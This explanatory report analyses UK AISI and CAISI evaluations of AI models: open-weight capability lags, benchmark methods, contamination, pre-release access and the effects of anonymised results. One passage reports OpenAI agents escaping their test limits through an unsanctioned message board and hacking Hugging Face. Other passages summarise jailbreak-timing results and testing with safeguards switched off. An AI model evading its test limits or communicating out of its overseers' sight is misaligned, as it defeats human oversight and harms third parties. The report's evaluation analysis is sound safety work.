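The open models did worse on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best hacking model of its time. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore longer than the four to seven months AISI gives as its main result.

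AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. When a model stalls on one, AISI also cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of a long job. Even so, these results favour task length over benchmark tuning as an explanation, at least for hacking, because the open models were fairly close on AISI's short tasks, which are private.

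AISI concluded that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. This is plausible, but the new figure comes from two models, and AISI did not publish the 2025 results or name the models behind them. The new figure also covers only closed models that an open model had matched, which leaves out Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would repeat their jumps.

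Open models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models being compared always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. An attacker could make about 70 range attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, but extra attempts help only if the model has some chance of success.

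AISI said it would test Kimi K3 in the same way once Moonshot released the weights, but it does not appear to have published that comparison by early December 2026. It published the joint assessment with CAISI on 23 July, before the weights were due. The two institutes could run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they did not report a lag in months.

Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved this on about 20 of the 41 tasks. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3's overall hacking score a wide margin of error because they estimated it from ExploitBench alone.

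Kimi K3 also completed the whole range in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview had done so in April, which puts the lag at about three months if the only measure is whether a model has ever solved the range. Kimi K3 looks much weaker when judged by the average number of steps. Irregular tested a copy of the model on its own servers, and its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on short technical tasks, in line with AISI's finding that open models do best on those.

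### How CAISI turns many benchmarks into one lag

According to Longterm Wiki, CAISI compared three Chinese models from DeepSeek with US models on 19 measures in September 2025, and the US models did better on most measures. In November, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release. In May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

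To get this figure, CAISI combines its benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each student is and how hard each exam question is from the same set of answers. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

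p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of passing a task whose difficulty equals its ability. On a task of difficulty 1, a model with ability 0 has a 27% chance and a model with ability 2 has a 73% chance. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual passes and failures, using results from 35 models in both its May and July reports. It gives equal weight to each subject area, and to each benchmark within an area.

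Like the method for linking an old test to a new one, the formula assumes that a harder task lowers every model's odds of success by the same factor. CAISI can therefore compare two models that took different tests, as long as enough other models took both tests. It used the formula to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32% score on a set of 285 hacking tasks from the model's results on some of them.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, Opus 4.6 would have a 76% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, and GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance.

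To convert the score gap into months, CAISI matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with a US model that had a similar score, GPT-5, which was about eight months older. It also fitted a trend line to each country's record-setting models, and the US line runs roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. US models gained about 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 58 points a month. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score has a margin of error of 28 points, about half a month at that pace, so chance has little effect on the lag.

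The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests, but it scored 32% to Opus 4.6's 46% on the hacking tasks and 46% to 63% on abstract reasoning. A single ability score cannot show these differences. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it did not pick tests to suit a conclusion, but other reasonable weights would still give a different lag, smaller with more weight on mathematics and larger with more weight on hacking.

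CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model on par with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and with Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. It therefore lags by about six months overall and four months in hacking. The fall in the overall lag from eight months in May to six in July overstates the progress. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro took seven of the same tests in software, science and mathematics, and none of the differences between their scores was clearly larger than chance. The improvement probably comes from better hacking results, or from a change in the mix of tests, since the July report does not list the abstract reasoning test on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly.

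CAISI compares US models with Chinese ones, not closed models with open ones. The two comparisons are similar because the leading Chinese models it tests have open weights. But a US open-weight model such as Amazon Ergo, which Raschka puts 175 days behind the closed frontier, would not count towards CAISI's line for Chinese models, however good it was.

### Why the estimates differ

In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind closed ones on average since January, on an index that combines many kinds of test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, found a longer lag in hacking for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

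| Estimate | Open-weight model | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, from Artificial Analysis | Several, up to 2025 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, from METR | Several, up to 2025 | Long tasks, mostly software | Up to 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Leaders since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
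| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber range | Over 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber range | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 | General | 3.1 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2.1 months |

The choice of tests can change a model's measured lag from two months to eight. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months older. On CAISI's suite, it was eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 74% to Opus 4.6's 79% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, but 44% to 60% on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. Z.ai similarly placed GLM-5.2's coding between Opus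 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

These gaps fit AISI's suggestion that open-model developers tune for well-known benchmarks, but PortBench could also be harder or just different. DeepSeek V4 Pro was far behind even on CAISI's public hacking tasks. Private tests don't always produce long lags either, since AISI's private hacking tasks gave one of the shorter ones.

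Task length affects the lag more consistently. Both open-weight models that AISI tested were further behind closed models on the cyber range than on the short tasks, and the lag on METR's long tasks was twice the lag on the Artificial Analysis index.

The two institutes' token budgets are hard to compare. CAISI allowed one million "weighted" tokens on its hacking tasks and on PortBench. It counts everything the model writes in full, new text it reads at 23%, and all text it reads, including repeats, at 2%. An agent that wrote 100,000 tokens and read 20 million, of which 500,000 were new, would have used 615,000 weighted tokens. AISI's 2.5 million tokens therefore can't be treated as a budget two and a half times as large. But both institutes matched GLM-5.2's hacking to Opus 4.6 despite using different tasks and budgets, which makes a four-month lag on short hacking tasks the best-supported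 figure in the table.

Too little effort in testing can also make open models look weaker than they are. Testers often run them on their own servers, where a wrong setting can lower the score, so CAISI first reproduced some of the developers' published results. For mathematics, it also used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. AISI did no special tuning and thinks it slightly underestimated the open models. Attackers can retrain an open model for hacking, but neither institute tested a model retrained this way.

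Both institutes tested the closed models' hacking ability with the developers' filters switched off. GLM-5.2, an open model, refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards. An open model could already be more useful than a closed one to an attacker whom the closed model's filters would block.

A lag in months does not measure the gap in ability. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on hacking, but it scored 21% on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview, only two months older, scored 57%. If lags stayed between four and seven months, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

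It is disputed whether an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, that models as capable as Mythos Preview had arrived. Barry's estimate suggests otherwise. If it counts from GLM-5.3's release, the model was level with the closed models of mid-March at the latest, before Mythos Preview appeared. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in drawing attention to the dangers of open ones. But it argues that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits without human help, which could be true even if GLM-5.3 succeeds less often.

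## What official access adds to public benchmarks

AISI took both ends of its December 2025 estimate of the open-weight lag from outside data, so a reader could have made the same estimate. Unlike such a reader, AISI sees some models before release, tests them with safeguards off, keeps its tasks private, uses the same methods on every company's models, can call on security agencies and paid experts, and can tell officials what it finds without waiting to publish it. Private organisations share most of these advantages, and some matter much less for measuring trends than for deciding about one model.

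### Seeing models early

AISI plots each model at its public release date, so getting access two weeks earlier adds almost nothing to its estimate of a trend. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about 7% in two weeks, far less than the error in the estimate for any single model. Early access matters for decisions about the model itself. If AISI finds a way round the safeguards before release, the developer can fix it before criminals start looking for it, and officials have some time to prepare a warning.

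Other outside bodies also have this kind of access. METR measured an early version of Mythos Preview, and Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on its own hacking suites. Irregular thanked OpenAI for the depth of testing it allowed but didn't give the dates or terms of its access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies generally give access to their private models voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". Chan thinks this leads to short testing windows and limited connections to the models. AISI's memoranda with developers don't give it a legal right to access models either, although companies probably find it harder to refuse a government than a non-profit.

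Evaluators can test much less in a few days of early access than in a few weeks. In a 2024 account of its early lessons, AISI described three tiers of testing. The lightest consists of automated tests that take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. The middle tier adds hand-tuning, new attack strategies and some work by experts, and takes one to two weeks. The heaviest can take several weeks and can include studies with volunteers and full expert red-teaming, in which specialists attack and probe the model. AISI's four days with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 would have been long enough only for the lightest tier.

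AISI has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one the developer will release. But this could underestimate the released model's capabilities if later checkpoints are more capable, as AISI thinks they were for Mythos Preview.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that testing just before release is too late, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or in the company's own tests. An institute that receives a model two weeks before release cannot prevent such harm. A case from July 2026 supports his argument. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister from Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, describes how several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging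 Face, a platform for sharing models and data. According to Axios, OpenAI was doing safety testing at the time.

### Testing with safeguards off

Public benchmarks mostly run on the version of a model that customers get. A refusal and a failure both score zero, so AISI asks developers for a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It also asks for the ability to switch the surrounding filters on and off.

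On dangerous tasks, this difference can distort a trend badly. Suppose a 2024 model can solve 20% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses 5% of them, while a 2026 model can solve 60% but refuses half. If refusals fall evenly across the tasks, a public tester would record scores of 19% and 30%. The public score would rise by 11 points while actual ability rose by 40. There is little distortion in mathematics or ordinary programming, where models have little reason to refuse.

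This advantage depends on the developer's consent, which private evaluators can also get. Irregular, a private company, reported that GPT-6 Astra wrote working exploits for real software in the company's tests. A model that refuses such work could not have done this, so OpenAI probably relaxed its safeguards for Irregular too.

AISI wrote in 2024 that high-quality testing needs fine-tuning access, but it still often lacked this access at the time of the Trends Report. Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, so a university laboratory can study that model more thoroughly in this respect than AISI can study most closed models.

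Results with safeguards off show what a model can do if its safeguards fail. Such failures are realistic, because AISI found a jailbreak that worked across a range of harmful requests in every system it tested.

### Tasks that companies have not seen

When the questions and answers of a public benchmark end up in a model's training data, the model can pass by remembering. Testers call this contamination. If a model would solve a share p of the tasks by skill, and a share c of the tasks have leaked and the model always passes those, its score is

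score = c + (1 − c) × p

A model with a true success rate of 40% would score 55% if a quarter of the tasks had leaked and it solved all of those. If an older model had the same ability but had seen none of the tasks, a chart would show 15 points of progress where there was none. Leaks tend to build up the longer a benchmark is public, so they are likely to make a trend too steep.

There are many reasons to suspect benchmark contamination in 2026, but little clean evidence of its size. Contamination could explain GPT-6 Astra's drop on the rebuilt ExploitBench and DeepSeek V4 Pro's longer lag on CAISI's tests, but so could harder tests. Axios reports that Cisco has stopped relying on public tests for its own security models and built an internal one because it had no better way to measure them.

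A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so every test sends the developer AISI's task and a record of each successful attempt, which is close to an answer key. If the developer logs these exchanges, an unpublished task might stop being private the first time AISI uses it, so AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log them. Even with such guarantees, companies can train on similar exercises, since capture-the-flag tasks are common online.

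Irregular, which is not a government body, also has private tasks. Its FrontierCyber suite uses another way to reduce the risk that a model has seen the answers in training. It gives the model a security goal on current, off-the-shelf software or hardware in which nobody has planted a weakness. Some challenges require a vulnerability that nobody has yet found, so the training data cannot contain their answers.

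### The same tests for every company

Developers test their own models for dangerous abilities, but a company cannot get a rival's model with its safeguards off, and it has little reason to adopt a rival's tests. A neutral outsider can run the same tests on every company's models, and it doesn't have to be a government. AISI did so on more than 30 models from 2022 onwards. METR also tests models from competing companies, and its results go back to GPT-2 in 2019. Artificial Analysis covers many more models, but only their general abilities.

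Before AISI receives a model, it writes down its methods, its scoring rules and the kinds of claim it expects to make, and drafts the report. This procedure, which it calls preregistration, gives staff fewer chances to adjust a method because a result surprised them. Some choices remain, because staff cannot settle the details of how to get the best performance from a model until they have access to it.

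In a Commons exchange recorded by Westminster Brief in May 2026, a minister called AISI one of the only laboratories in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they released models. But AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. It wrote on 1 December that it expected to test other companies' models in the future. Until it does, Zero Energy cannot show whether OpenAI is ahead or several companies have reached the same level.

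### Intelligence and paid experts

Governments have information about real attackers that other organisations cannot buy, whereas any organisation with enough money can hire specialists. METR paid contractors to do its tasks while being timed, and Lyptus Research used ten security professionals. AISI wrote in 2024 that working out how a model could lead to harm often requires highly sensitive details about specific routes to harm and the people who might use them, and that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to build these details into their tests.

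Access to classified intelligence is probably official evaluators' strongest claim to an exclusive advantage, and also the hardest for outsiders to check. If an intelligence agency told AISI which step in making a weapon most often defeats terrorists, AISI could write questions about that step, and a score on them would mean much more than a score on general chemistry. But AISI could not explain publicly why it had chosen those questions.

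Zero Energy, whose design the NCSC reviewed, partly shows what official help contributes. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators had a dedicated workstation, and the network signed or encrypted its internal traffic. The models had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the main administrator account in the research part.

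Although experts reviewed the range, it was still not typical. It left out cloud services, and AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because the feature did not work well in the simulation. Turning it off may have made the range easier, since the models' goal was to steal a login secret.

Irregular found a similar jump in ability without any government's help. On FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used database system, a browser component and an up-to-date mobile device. On Irregular's ten longer attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. FrontierCyber measures progress better than Zero Energy because it has many tasks and GPT-6 Astra failed most of them, which leaves room to measure later models. Zero Energy went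 from no solves to a solve in every completed run within two models.

FrontierCyber has a weakness that its overall total hides. Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, and the predictions were poor.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones, so the total number solved is more informative than the breakdown by difficulty. AISI's difficulty levels could have the same problem, because they describe the experience a human would need, which may not match what is difficult for a model.

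### What a reader could have known in December 2025

The table compares the main findings of AISI's Trends Report with what anyone could already have found when AISI published it. This comparison is the easiest way to judge the value of official access.

| Finding in the Trends Report | Already public | What AISI added |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software tasks | METR's time horizons, doubling about every seven months | A second set of tasks, with similar results |
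| Length of hacking tasks | Peters's study, with a doubling time of about five months | Private tasks and a much longer horizon |
| Effect of scaffolds on software work | Results on SWE-bench | A comparison of existing results |
| Lag of open-weight models | The Artificial Analysis index and METR's horizons | The calculation |
| Self-replication skills | AISI's own earlier RepliBench paper and results | More recent results |
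| Biology and chemistry | General science tests such as GPQA | Practical laboratory questions, expert baselines and protocols that people had tried in a laboratory |
| Help for non-experts | Little | An experiment comparing people with and without a model |
| Strength of safeguards | Results of a public attack competition, in a joint paper with the company Gray Swan AI | Expert time needed to defeat several companies' safeguards |

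On software, AISI's results added very little to what was already public. METR had already put o3's 50% time horizon at well over an hour, so a reader would have expected the best models to pass more than half of METR's one-hour tasks. AISI's finding of a success rate over 40% on its own tasks of an hour or more was mainly useful as a check on METR's results.

For hacking, the public estimate gave a better idea of the pace of progress than the Trends Report did, but a much worse idea of what models could already do. Peters's doubling time of five months was closer than the Trends Report's eight to the 4.7 months that AISI estimated two months later. This was partly luck, since Peters's trend covered about five years and AISI's 4.7 months covers only the period since late 2024. But Peters had put the best models' time horizon at minutes when AISI put it at over an hour.

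Mythos Preview finished AISI's eight-hour tasks when both rates implied an 80% horizon of well under an hour, so neither reader would have expected the result. Private tests measured the jump sooner and more reliably than public tests could have, but they did not predict it.

The laboratory results had the weakest public substitutes. A public science test can measure whether a model knows the facts, but not whether a novice using the model can write a protocol that works. Testing this requires volunteers, specialists who can judge the results safely, and a laboratory to check some of them. A university or company could pay for such a study, but it would still have to decide how much to publish about a dangerous procedure. The Trends Report therefore added much more to the public evidence on biological weapons risk than to the evidence on how fast software agents were improving.

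The safeguard tests are also hard to replace. Members of the public who try to break a chatbot's protections risk a ban, and they have no model without safeguards to compare the answers with. AISI could make that comparison because the companies cooperated. The public competition with Gray Swan AI tested some of the same things. AISI used data from the competition to show that a model's GPQA score explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack.

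### How officials use the results

AISI can brief ministers and security agencies on results it has not published. Outsiders cannot see those briefings, so the evidence that officials use AISI's results comes from public warnings.

AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview reached business leaders within weeks. According to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), the government wrote to them on 16 April about rapidly changing cyber risks, and its announcement cited AISI's analysis of Mythos. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, published a separate letter in the *Financial Times* urging organisations to raise their basic security standards.

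The clearest case came on 1 December 2026, when AISI and the NCSC both published. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh wrote that the "unrelenting progress" of frontier models had changed the risk calculation for every organisation. The NCSC called the Zero Energy result "a significant step up in cyber capability", as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports, and told organisations to expose less to the internet and patch faster. The security firm fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* adds that the NCSC considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, and that only the urgency of its advice is new.

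Zero Energy supports some parts of that warning better than others. It is good evidence that models can now move through a well-defended network without help, so an old risk analysis that assumed otherwise needs revising. It is weaker support for reducing what an organisation exposes to the internet, because a mistake in the range's router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. It also does not show whether faster patching would have stopped the models, because AISI notes that the range's software had updates only from before September 2026, and it tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Both measures are still sound advice, and the NCSC recommended them before these models existed.

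The trend more strongly supports the claim that analyses from 2025 are out of date than the single result does. If the length of hacking tasks that models can finish has doubled every 4.7 months, it is now about six times what it was a year ago. The rate also gives organisations a rough idea of how often to redo their analysis, which a single solved range cannot do.

The NCSC also publishes longer assessments, such as *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which covers how AI is changing cyberattacks and the threat up to 2028. The NCSC's assessment staff draw on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work, open sources and expert advice from government partners. Their list of sources does not single out AISI, so the assessment is weaker evidence of AISI's influence than the December warning. Such assessments also have to cover things AISI does not measure, such as which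 groups want to attack Britain and how well British organisations defend themselves. Test results can inform only the part about what attackers' tools will be able to do.

In its previous assessment, which covered the period to 2027, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI-enabled tools would spread intrusion abilities to more states and other groups, and almost certain that keeping pace with frontier AI would be critical to cyber resilience. AISI's measurements of the open-weight lag are directly relevant to the first judgment. In early November 2026, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* went further and warned that the UK faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It put much of the blame on years of cheap technology, which testing AI models would not reveal.

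Officials also use outside results, as the NCSC's list of sources shows. AISI offers speed and a shared understanding. NCSC staff who reviewed the design of Zero Energy already knew what a solve would mean when the results arrived. The agency had its warning ready on the day AISI published, 18 days after AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Access by consent and proposed legal powers

All of these advantages, except the link with security agencies, depend on companies' cooperation, which has been uneven from the start. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers promised to let AISI test models before release. Before the 2024 election, the Commons science committee was worried by reports that AISI could not get some models, according to Computer Weekly. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, said the next government should be ready to legislate quickly if regulators lacked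 the powers they needed. By the end of 2024, AISI had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

The arrangement failed again in September 2026. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not give AISI their new models to test, and wrote that this was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The companies may have refused because the US government had reportedly asked developers not to share unreleased models, a request it had withdrawn by October. AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by 10 November. AISI can fill a gap like this in a trend line by testing the missing models later, but any warning needed before release would come too late.

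Several committees of MPs took up the question that autumn. In her letter of 4 September, Onwurah asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough after the Hugging Face breach. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry in October and, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with AISI.

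The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report, *Guardrails for growth*, followed on 18 November. It praised AISI's work but concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. Voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when a company and a public body disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee lists ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of legal powers over model access, of independent checks on companies' safety claims, and of any power to halt a model. It makes recommendations on each gap, and wants a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm as well as narrower laws.

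On 23 September, before the report came out, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee, so a formal reply is due in January 2027.

A legal right of access would fix only some of these problems. It would stop a company from withdrawing because of a commercial dispute or an unwelcome result, and it could cover fine-tuning access, which AISI often lacks. It might also ease the worry Chan described about staying on good terms with companies. But the committee points out that the firms behind most of the leading models are headquartered in the United States or China, outside UK jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer could then release later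 there, or not at all. And if the US government told American companies not to share a model, as it reportedly did in September, a British law would leave them facing conflicting demands from two governments.

If the law compelled companies to give AISI access to their models, AISI could also lose some of the help that makes its tests good. In 2024 it asked for regular discussions with the developer's engineers, who know best how to get the most out of a model, and for the results of the developer's internal tests. A law can require a company to provide access to its model much more easily than it can require engineers to be forthcoming.

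A right to test models would not by itself be enough to decide whether to allow a release. AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too immature for its evaluations to certify a model as safe, and that governments still had to decide which abilities should trigger which precautions. The committee found the same gap two years later, and put the lack of definitions of acceptable harm first on its list.

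## What is lost when models are not named

AISI depends on companies' goodwill for most of its access to closed models, and it did not say in the Trends Report which company's model earned which score. Anonymisation means publishing results without identifying the model or company behind each one, and it can be partial or thorough.

Publishers hide the least when they give each model a false name and keep it in every test. Readers don't know who made the "Green" model, but they can see how it did at hacking, chemistry and refusing harmful requests. A publisher hides more by starting the labels afresh on each chart, because Model A on one chart may be a different model from Model A on the next. Other charts have no labels and show only a point for each model at its release date. A single line for the leading model hides the most, because readers can't see how far apart the models were or how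 many the publisher tested.

Readers learn the most from pseudonyms that stay the same across tests, but these are also the riskiest for companies. Anyone who identifies Green from one test learns Green's results on all the others.

### AISI's practice since 2024

AISI published its first technical results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, in May 2024. It tested five publicly available models and called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow throughout. Most of the models rarely answered harmful questions when AISI simply asked them, but Green answered up to 28% of AISI's private set. Green also completed less than 10% of short software tasks, while Purple and Blue completed 20–40%. The model that refused least was therefore one of the less capable at these tasks, which is more reassuring than the reverse would have been. Readers can also see from the colours that Yellow is missing from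 the safeguard results.

Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders did not know the models' names or whether AISI had tested the latest versions. But AISI sent each developer the detailed findings on its own model.

In November 2024, AISI and its US counterpart named the model they had tested, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than disguising it. Their report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes the tests in more than 45 pages and includes the instructions for one of the automated graders. A named test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December. On 26 November 2025, AISI published named results on whether three of Anthropic's Claude models, one of them a pre-release version, would act against their users' intentions. Three weeks later it published the Trends Report, in which results are not labelled with model names.

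The government later kept to this position. In January 2026 Narayan was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

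AISI named older models again in April 2026, when it published its evaluation of Mythos Preview. One chart shows scores on the two easier levels of hacking task for named models going back to GPT-3.5 Turbo, from November 2022. AISI had tested the older models under the same conditions as for the Trends Report, so the chart identifies the models behind much of the data it had published without names four months earlier. In May, AISI did the same for task length. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a chart that labels older models such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

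### The safeguard findings

Readers lose the most from anonymity in the Trends Report's chapter on safeguards. AISI measured how long its specialists took to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests. It made four comparisons without naming the models.

| What AISI compared | Quicker to defeat | Slower to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
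| Two recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | About ten times as long |
| One model, on other harmful requests and on biological ones | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

Of the two systems released six months apart, the earlier could be attacked through a weakness that was already public, while the later required a new attack. The attacks worked on 98% of requests to the earlier system and 89% of requests to the later one.

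AISI does not say whether the same company made both systems. If one company did, the 40-fold difference means its defences improved a great deal in six months. If two companies did, much of the difference may have nothing to do with time, because AISI also found that two recent models from different companies differed about tenfold. A tenfold gap between the companies would leave a fourfold improvement, and a larger gap would leave less. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* shows that readers took the finding as a statement about AI safeguards in general.

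A customer choosing between AI products learns from these numbers that some recent systems are far easier to abuse than others, but not which ones to avoid. The comparison between companies also covers only biological misuse, which few customers worry about. The 10-minute figure for other harmful requests is probably more relevant to a firm that wants a chatbot on its website, but AISI gives it for only one unnamed model.

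The customer could ask the supplier for its AISI result. Companies can publish such results, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6. If suppliers with good results share them and the others don't, a refusal suggests a poor result. But this works only for customers who are important enough to get an answer and know what to ask.

A regulator can do a little more. AISI attributes the differences between systems mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences and which products they choose to give the best ones. This suggests that the weaker companies could do better if they tried, which supports a general rule, such as a minimum standard for all leading models. But it gives a regulator no grounds for acting against any particular company. Officials who work with AISI may know the names, but Parliament and the courts do not.

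Rival developers learn the most from the numbers, because they can combine them with what AISI has told them privately. A company whose model was broken in half an hour knows from the Trends Report that a competitor's lasted about ten times as long, so better protection is technically possible. It does not learn what the competitor did differently, although AISI mentions a training method from OpenAI and a monitoring system from Anthropic as examples of the measures behind the progress. The chapter names companies when it credits them with progress, but not when it reports weaknesses in their models.

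### What else readers lose

When a model is not named, readers cannot compare its score with other scores for the same model. AISI's later results name models. Its April score for Mythos Preview on expert-level hacking tasks was 73%, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 68.6% for the same model, from an AISI evaluation published a few weeks later. The reason may be harmless, such as a change in the set of tasks, but readers can ask about the difference only because the model was named both times. The developer of an unnamed model can check its own score, but it has little reason to complain in public if the score is too high.

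Names also let other researchers reanalyse the results. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that measured how much the opinions of 76,977 people in the UK changed after they discussed political issues with AI models. Several of the researchers work at AISI, which reused the results in the Trends Report without the models' names.

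In the Trends Report, AISI wrote that larger models were more persuasive, whether open or closed. The paper supports this for the open models, which the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way. Each tenfold increase in the computing power behind these models added 1.83 percentage points to their effect on opinions. For closed models, the researchers found no reliable link. The increase was 0.32 points, with a confidence interval from −1.18 to 1.85.

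The Trends Report chart shows the models only as unlabelled points, but AISI refers readers to a paper that names them. In that paper, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), which are both probably much larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, probably the same size as the March one, moved them by only 8.6. The training that companies give a model after its basic training evidently mattered more than size. A reader who sees only the chart cannot tell that two of the points are versions of one model. Most of the other charts have no such paper.

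Missing models are harder to notice when a report doesn't name the ones it covers. MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* gives one count, and Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records a minister's answer that AISI had tested over 30 by October 2025. Neither count comes with a list of the models. AISI warns that the Trends Report may not include all recent models, but a reader can't tell whether a company is absent because it refused access, AISI did not choose its models, or AISI left the results out.

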